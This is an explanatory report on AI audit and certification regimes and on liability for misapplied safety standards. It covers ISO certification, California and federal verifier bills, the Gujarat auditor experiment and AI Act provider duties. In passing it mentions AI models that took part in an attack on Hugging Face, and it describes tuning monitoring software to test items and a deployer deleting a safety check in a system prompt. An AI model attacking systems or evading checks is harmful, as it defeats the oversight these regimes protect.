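Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an American certifier. The company later discovered the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, probably within the certificate's normal three-year term. Schellman may still have done its work well, since its auditors sample records and Anthropic's own staff had also missed the gap.

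### Who checks the certifier

Schellman issued its certificate under an accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). An accreditation body periodically reviews a certifier's procedures and files and observes some of its audits. Accreditation bodies from different countries also evaluate one another, so that a buyer in Germany can rely on a certificate issued under an American accreditation.

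| Who checks | What they check | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier | The company's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The accreditation body | The certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules on what auditors must know about the technology and how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit. Without such rules, a certifier could send auditors of factory quality systems to audit a developer of language models, or win the contract by offering too short an audit.

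None of the bodies in this chain has to test a model. Each checks whether the one below it follows the proper procedure, which makes the certificate more reliable only as evidence about the management system.

#### Certificates without accreditation

A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. ISO does not forbid it, and an unaccredited certifier may be competent. The earliest certificates were unaccredited because accreditation bodies needed time to set up their programmes.

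The buyer of a certificate from an unaccredited certifier has only the certifier's word that it did the work properly. An accredited certifier is not allowed to sell its clients advice on building the management system it will certify. An unaccredited one could write Example AI's procedures in March and certify them in June, with no accreditation body to object. Its certificate would name the same standard as an accredited certifier's and could look almost identical.

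A careful buyer checks the accreditation body's own directory to confirm that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier accredited only for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, is not accredited for AI. The buyer also checks that the accreditation body is one it recognises, because a group of certifiers can set up a body to accredit themselves.

### New systems for approving AI verifiers

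US legislators have begun to design a different kind of approval, for organisations that judge an AI system's risks and not just its paperwork. Most of these schemes call such organisations independent verification organisations (IVOs). The schemes draw on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for licensed private bodies.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Must developers use it? |
|---|---|---|
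| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; auditor registry due by 1 January 2029 | No, but auditors must register |
| Connecticut HB 5222, pilot | Passed by both chambers in 2026 | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers |

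#### California's approved verifiers

Governor Newsom signed both California bills on the same day, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but California will have no approved verifiers until its Government Operations Agency decides how to choose them.

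The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing a system's risks and identifying the metrics for doing so. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation over failings such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each year, every IVO must report any funding changes that bear on its independence.

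The bill was more ambitious in July. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have published standards for AI systems themselves: a minimum standard for complying with the law and an "advanced" one reflecting emerging best practices. Legislators removed the commission, so California will now decide who may verify AI systems, and the verifiers will propose their own tests. Having a private verifier set the tests instead of the developer is an improvement only if the verifier has less reason to want the developer to pass.

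Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do will gain little protection in court. Legislators abandoned an earlier plan to shield certified developers from liability. Under the final Act, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The Alliance argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some force, since a firm could need ANAB's approval for one kind of audit and California's for another. But the two approvals would not simply duplicate each other, because the ISO chain doesn't cover whether a model is dangerous. SB 813 also requires the agency, as far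 as practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements.

#### California's auditor registry

AB 1405 applies to more auditors but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not testing how well a model answers questions about viruses when the test is unrelated to a legal requirement.

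Registration is closer to a listing than to accreditation. An auditor supplies its contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, any certifications it holds and its standard procedure. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number, but does not have to test the auditor's competence first. The law requires the auditor to display the number in its advertising, which may make it look more official than it is.

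The rules on conduct are more useful:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, which rules out writing a company's controls and then auditing them.
- Nobody may work on an audit of a company where, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
- The report must disclose the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access.

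The bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. That would have stopped them from using a favourable report to get hired. The final version allows auditors to start negotiating for a job the day after the work ends.

The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency must refer the matter to the state's accountancy board.

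#### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may authorise up to five IVOs to check AI models against standards for preventing harm. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such schemes and sponsored SB 813, welcomed the vote. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes gains "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. None of the other schemes has a planned evaluation. Because the pilot is limited to five IVOs, Connecticut can stop it if the results are poor.

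The federal proposals would make verification compulsory. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The verifier would check that the company follows its framework and judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

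In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from that draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, while a third-party auditor would certify that a large developer follows its own framework. Separating the two jobs makes sense because they need different expertise and readers would be less likely to confuse the findings.

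The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed the FRONTIER Act by early December.

Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers rigorous. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", with the government revoking the licences of those whose work fails in practice. That could work for hiring software or medical chatbots, where errors are frequent enough to be counted, but it is less convincing for catastrophic risk. If a careless verifier lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 1%, it will most likely go a decade without one, and its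 record will look the same as a careful competitor's. It may also win more clients by being quicker and easier to satisfy.

A regulator would have to judge such verifiers by their work, for instance by repeating some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards.

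### When the audited company pays

SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass but does not address the more ordinary worry that companies will not rehire a strict verifier.

That worry is greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients. If a thorough audit costs $2.5 million a year, a verifier with four developers as clients earns $10 million a year and loses a quarter of that when one leaves. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

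Refusing fees reduces a certifier's dependence on the company it checks but doesn't remove it. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few nonprofits could have paid for that access themselves, and a company that gives an investigator access can refuse it next time.

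#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom each plant used to choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years. They divided 473 plants at random. The control group of 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 got a new one with four changes:

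- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who had plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new system than under the old, so the improvement wasn't due to better people getting the work.

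Pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the control group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as its general rule.

The experiment can't cleanly show which change had the most effect, since plants received them all together. It also relied on repeatable measurements, which AI auditors often lack. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model's risk is "low". The method would suit narrower claims, such as whether monitoring software blocks 95 of 100 harmful actions, though repeating even some of those tests would take a second team of specialists.

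Paying auditors centrally looks easier. The federal draft would let CAISI charge large developers fees, so Congress could have CAISI use those fees to pay verifiers and assign them to companies. With so few developers, random assignment would not hide anybody's identity or prevent every favour, but it would stop a company from dismissing a strict verifier. None of the American provisions described above includes such a rule, although this reform has the best evidence behind it.

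### New York City's audit law

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because a regulator received them and could shut plants down. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, has had much weaker enforcement. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results online.

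The main measure is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer can therefore publish a bad result and still comply, although publishing it might lead to a discrimination claim.

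For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law also requires. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

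The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), concluded that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law ineffectively. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right place.

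Complaints were bound to be rare because rejected candidates seldom know that software made the decision. California's registry has a similar weakness. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but the people best placed to notice a lenient audit are the auditor's staff and the company that benefited from it. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation if they speak up. It would be stronger if the agency also reviewed a few audits each year without waiting for a complaint.

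### When a certifier is liable

People who relied on a bad certificate may be able to sue the certifier. A certifier that expects to pay damages for its mistakes has a reason to be careful even if no regulator is monitoring it.

#### *Hanberry v. Hearst*

In the leading American case, Zayda Hanberry sued Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. She said that she bought a pair of shoes after seeing that they carried the magazine's seal, then slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. Hearst neither made nor sold the shoes, but the magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry alleged that it had not properly examined the shoes.

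In 1969 a California appeals court allowed Hanberry to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, because Hearst had presented itself as having special knowledge, had lent its seal for its own commercial benefit and had meant shoppers to rely on it. The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, as a manufacturer might be. It reasoned that an endorser who doesn't claim to have tested every item should not be liable for a manufacturing fault in one of them. The court decided only whether Hanberry had a valid claim, not whether Hearst had been careless.

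A hospital that bought a dosing assistant because of a certificate could use the same argument. The patient would find it harder, because they probably never heard of the certificate. American courts sometimes allow another claim, for negligently carrying out a service that protects third parties. It could apply if the developer relied on the certifier's tests instead of running its own and physical harm resulted.

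Purely financial losses are harder to recover. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an accounting firm owes a general duty of care when auditing only to its client. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation if they belong to a limited group that the auditor meant to influence. An investor who happened to read a verifier's report on a developer would usually fall outside that group.

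All of these claims depend heavily on the certificate's wording. *Good Housekeeping* vouched for the product, whereas a certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 vouches for a management system. If a patient is injured, that certifier can respond that it never told anyone the model was safe. A narrower certificate exposes the certifier to less liability, but it also gives less assurance to the person relying on it.

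#### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 and the company collapsed, so there was little point in suing it. Many of the women instead sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system under EU law.

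One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in the German courts. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Schmitt argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of TÜV. In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Whether it then owed patients compensation was a matter for national law.

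National courts have reached different results from there.

| Court | Year | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Court of Justice | 2017 | Rejected Schmitt's claim, as nothing had given TÜV cause for suspicion |
| French Court of Cassation | 2018 | Overturned an appeal ruling in TÜV's favour and ordered a new hearing |
| German Federal Court of Justice | 2020 | Held in another PIP case that a notified body's duties also protect patients, who can sue if it breaches them |
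| Paris Court of Appeal | 2021 | Found TÜV negligent and liable to some of the women |

Holding a certifier liable can take many years. The women who won in Paris had received their implants more than a decade earlier, and disputes over who qualified for compensation and how much they should receive continued afterwards.

For AI, the 2017 judgment would matter most when a certifier has ignored a warning. Suppose a notified body approves a face recognition system and later reads a credible study showing that it fails on dark-skinned faces. If the body does nothing until the next scheduled audit, an injured person has a much better case than Schmitt did. Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before inspectors arrived, and a developer could likewise hide a training run. Only the highest of the AI Assurance Levels is meant to rule out such deception.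 The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, but the AI Act expressly requires only periodic audits.

#### Immunity or insurance

Under the Great American AI Act draft, verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. One argument for this immunity is that the draft deals with catastrophes, and a verifier earning $10 million a year could not pay for $1 billion in damage. Competent organisations are already scarce, and they might decline the work if one mistake could bankrupt them.

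Full immunity goes further than that argument requires. It would protect a verifier that never opened the files as fully as one that honestly missed an obscure flaw, and revoking a verifier's licence would not compensate anybody. Congress could cap the damages, or withhold immunity from grossly negligent verifiers, and still leave the market open to small organisations.

The AI Act, by contrast, requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their member state assumes the liability. An insurer that must pay for a verifier's mistakes will want to know how the verifier works before setting a premium.

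## What counts as misapplying a standard, and whose duty it was

A safety standard can fail when a developer chooses it or tests against it, when a certifier makes a mistake, or when a deployer puts the product to use. Different parties have the knowledge and control needed to prevent each kind of failure, so deciding who should answer for the harm requires first identifying which kind occurred.

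### Six failures

A developer can misapply a standard by using it outside its scope. Suppose Example AI tests a new agent, which can send email and make payments, against a standard for chatbots that only answer questions. The agent passes, but nobody has tested what it does with money. Unless the standard failed to state its scope, the failure is Example AI's, because the company knew what its agent could do and could have read the scope clause.

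Putting a system in the wrong risk class can remove most of the requirements. Under the AI Act, a system in one of the Annex III areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A vendor might claim this exemption for software that ranks job applicants, reasoning that a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter only looks at the top ten. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make classification the provider's responsibility, under the supervision of national authorities.

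The provider also controls how it describes the product. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider markets as useful for almost everything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows the product screening CVs. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The guidelines aren't binding, but on this reading new marketing alone could change a product's legal class.

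A company can also run the required test badly. If Example AI's engineers train its monitoring software on the same 100 harmful actions that make up the test, a score of 98 may show only that the software has memorized them. The people who ran the training and the test could have prevented this, and few others would know about it. An auditor with access to the training records might find out, but a customer who sees only the score could not.

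Another case is a false claim of compliance, which Example AI makes if it announces that it meets a standard after running only six of the ten tests. Whoever signs the statement can check it first, while a hospital that repeats it in good faith usually can't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties on frontier AI rest on providers' own declarations, and who want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

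A system can comply with a standard when it is sold and still cause harm because a deployer uses it outside the conditions its compliance depended on. Suppose a developer tests its dosing assistant on adults, with a pharmacist checking each recommendation, and a hospital then uses it at night on a children's ward with no pharmacist on duty. The hospital controls its wards and rotas, but it can only respect limits it knows about, so the developer had to state them. The developer must also plan for misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a hospital using an adult tool on a child.

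Finally, someone may get hurt even when everybody does what the standard requires, because the standard itself is inadequate. Example AI's virus test, with its limit of 90 correct answers, was inadequate. The company did not misapply the standard, since it ran the right test properly and reported the result truthfully.

An investigator who looks only for departures from the text will clear everyone, but the fault lies in writing the standard or in choosing it. With a self-issued standard, the developer did both, so Example AI can't excuse itself by saying it followed the rules. A developer that uses a committee's standard has less control over the text, so its responsibility depends more on what it knew. If its own virologist had warned that the limit was too high, relying on the standard anyway would be hard to excuse. In either case, the employee who ran the test did the job properly, and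 disciplining that person would leave the limit at 90.

### Duties by role under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer roughly according to what each knows and controls. Its high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The table summarizes the twelve provider duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* and the main deployer duties in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

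| | Provider (Article 16) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment and register the system | Appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and tell affected workers about it |
| During use | Keep the logs it controls | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
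| If something goes wrong | Correct the system and inform the others involved | Report serious incidents to the provider first and then to the authorities |
| When an authority asks | Show that the system conforms | Cooperate |

A provider can't reduce these duties by writing its own standard, because they apply whichever standard it follows. A deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty covers some of the harm from inadequate standards, since ward staff may see patients reacting badly long before the developer does.

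The Act assigns these duties to companies, and in a large company a duty can end up being nobody's job. The Code of Practice goes further for signatories whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate four responsibilities, which are roughly supervising the work (risk oversight), managing the risk (risk ownership), helping and watching the managers (risk support and monitoring), and checking that the arrangement is adequate (risk assurance). Signatories must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. With responsibilities allocated this way, the risk owner can't easily say after a badly run test that testing was another team's job.

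### When a deployer or distributor becomes the provider

A company can take on all the provider's duties without ever training a model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, gives three ways for this to happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A reseller does this if it sells Example AI's hiring software as "TalentRank", although the two companies can agree to divide the duties differently.
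- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A company can do this by instructing a general chatbot to rank CVs.

Substantial modification is the hardest of these to recognise. The Act defines it as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a think-tank paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. It gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos. That is probably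 a substantial modification. Retraining the same software on the past year's applications is harder to classify, even if the results shift slightly between demographic groups.

Customers can therefore freely make the changes that the provider foresaw and tested in its first assessment, but the narrower that assessment was, the more often they will have to pay for a new one.

A company that becomes the provider through a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, but it doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system under the Act, but it must help the new provider. The July amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if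 it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

CERRE points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the company making the change to tell the original provider. The people who know most about how the system fails may therefore never learn that somebody needs their help.

It is also unclear how far a purpose has to change. HR staff might use an office chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates' experience while still ranking the candidates themselves. If that is enough of a change, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk systems, which seems out of proportion to the risk. The Commission wrote in its May 2026 draft on classification that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

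### A company fine-tunes an open-weight model

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the company's own data. This unintentionally makes the model more likely to answer dangerous questions about pathogens.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the start-up becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third as many computing operations as training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, and a start-up that used 10²¹ is at a thousandth of it.

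If the start-up can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. This model is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its threshold would fall by a factor of 30. A developer that keeps its computing power secret can therefore make it easier for others to become providers by accident. The European Commission still expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, and a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes.

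Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially changed what open-weight models could do. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation when a modification falls below the threshold. The guidelines seem to imply that the original developer remains responsible unless the start-up markets the model under its own name. That would leave the duty with a company that may not know about the fine-tuning and can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

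The gap mostly closes if the start-up sells the result for a high-risk use. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can each have duties. If the start-up sells hiring software, it is the provider of that software however little training it did. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systems placed on the market as high-risk, so the start-up can't rely on it. For a general chatbot outside the high-risk areas, however, the start-up has the knowledge and control but few of the duties. It would still misapply a standard if it advertised the original developer's safety scores, which came from tests of a different model.

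### A hospital removes a safeguard through a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's messages. Suppose the dosing assistant's prompt requires it to stop and call for a pharmacist before recommending more than twice the usual dose. Doctors complain about the interruptions, and the hospital's IT staff delete that instruction.

The one-third test doesn't apply because nobody has trained anything, but the deletion could still be a substantial modification. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes changes to safety thresholds and human oversight, and prompts that unlock new capabilities. Calling the pharmacist was part of the human oversight that the Act requires. Unless the developer's assessment allowed for the deletion, the hospital has probably become the provider and would need a new conformity assessment.

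The result changes if the developer offered a setting to turn off the pharmacist check. If it had tested the assistant without the check and explained in the instructions when that was safe, a hospital that followed them would still be only a deployer. But if the developer included the setting and tested the assistant only with the check on, it bears most of the blame because it knowingly offered an untested option. A developer that considers the check essential can also lock that part of the prompt.

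### A supplier updates the model after certification

Example AI builds its hiring software on a model it rents from another company over the internet. It assesses the software in March and obtains a certificate. In May the supplier replaces the model with a newer version under the same name and tells nobody. The software now ranks applicants differently, although neither Example AI nor its customers have changed anything.

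The supplier knew about the update, but Example AI could have protected itself. It could have insisted on a fixed version or notice of changes in the written agreement that Article 25 will require between them. It could also have rerun a few hundred old applications every week and compared the rankings. The supplier, as a provider of a general-purpose model, also has a duty to keep the documentation it gives to companies like Example AI up to date, and the Commission can already enforce this. Customers could have noticed only that the results were strange.

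According to CERRE, whether such an update is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. If it didn't, a literal reading of Article 25 might make the supplier the provider of hiring software it has never seen, because the supplier is a third party that has substantially modified a high-risk system. It makes more sense to keep Example AI as the provider, since it chose to build on a model that someone else could change, but the text doesn't clearly require this.

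Even an update that everyone knows about can cause harm. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the score to set alarms on the ward, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The first vendor improves its scoring under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. If some patients move to a lower risk class as a result, the second system will wait longer before raising the alarm for them, although nobody has changed that system. Each vendor may have met its duties. The hospital is best placed to test the two systems together, but Article 26 doesn't expressly require this.

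## Civil liability of developers and deployers

A patient who received ten times the right dose will usually sue for negligence or over a defective product. A safety standard can help or hurt either claim but seldom decides it. Injured people sometimes sue certifiers, as the women with PIP implants did, but most will first sue the system's developer or deployer.

### How a negligence claim works

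Suppose a child is hurt by the dosing assistant and the family sues the developer. They have to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed the child reasonable care. A company whose product could physically injure people usually does.
- Breach: the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done, for instance by never testing the assistant on children's doses.
- Causation: the child would have escaped harm if the developer had been careful, and the harm was a foreseeable result of carelessness. If the missing test would not have revealed the error, leaving it out did not cause the injury.
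- Damage: the child suffered a loss that the law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies, while purely financial loss often doesn't.

Safety standards matter mostly in deciding whether a developer or deployer breached its duty of care. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a test costs $50,000 and would cut the chance of a $10 million injury by two percentage points, P × L is $200,000. A developer that skipped the test would be negligent under this formula, even if no standard called for it.

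Hand had already ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a company can be liable for omitting a precaution even if its whole industry omits it. Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply receivers at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a receiver was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide what reasonable care requires.

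The same goes for a written industry standard. If every developer followed a standard that ignored children's doses, a court could find that they had all been careless.

### A company's own policy as evidence

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer sued after slipping on a puddle. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat Wal-Mart's manual for staff on dealing with spills as evidence of what the company itself regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. It reasoned that ordinary care is an objective test, so a company's opinion of it does not count. A company may also ask more of its staff than the law does, and the court did not want to discourage that. The court rejected only the instruction, so a jury could still see such a manual.

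The Texas Supreme Court similarly held in *FFE Transportation v. Fulgham* (2004) that a haulage company's own inspection policy did not by itself set the standard of care. California's Supreme Court was more receptive in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, holding that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. Many of the AI cases are in California, so developers there should expect juries to read their policies.

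None of these courts treats breaking a policy as automatic proof of negligence, but they differ over how much a policy counts and what the judge should tell the jury about it.

The concern in Indiana is similar to the objection that SB 53 rewards vague frameworks. If breaking a promise proved negligence, a developer that promised to block 95 of 100 harmful actions and blocked 90 would lose in court, while a rival that promised nothing and blocked 60 might not.

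A court can avoid that result by treating the policy as evidence of narrower facts. The first developer's policy shows that the developer knew about the danger and believed it could block 95 actions, both of which victims usually struggle to prove. The policy is also some evidence against the rival, because it suggests what a competent developer could achieve. This seems the best approach, but developers still have an incentive to write less down.

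Careful documentation may, on balance, protect a company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in the nuclear industry, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. Such records help only if the company did what it wrote down. An AI developer that did so can show a jury why it chose a threshold and how it responded when a model came close to it.

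California's SB 53 could make a large developer's own framework stronger evidence. Under the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a victim of a catastrophe could argue that breaking the framework broke the statute. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, and it would not help in a case as small as the child's.

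### When a promise creates a duty

A company sometimes takes on a duty of care by volunteering. The usual statement of the rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges and scholars. It applies to someone who undertakes services for another and should recognise that they are necessary to protect third parties. If that person performs carelessly and physical harm results, the injured third party can sue, provided that one of three further conditions is met:

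1. The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
2. The volunteer had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third party.
3. The harm happened because the other party or the third party relied on the undertaking.

Suppose a developer tells a clinic that it will screen every recommended dose for dangerous errors, so the clinic stops paying a pharmacist to check them. The developer then switches off the screening to make the software faster, and a patient gets a dangerous dose. The patient has a good claim under the third condition, even if the contract never mentioned screening, because the clinic relied on the developer's screening when it gave up its own.

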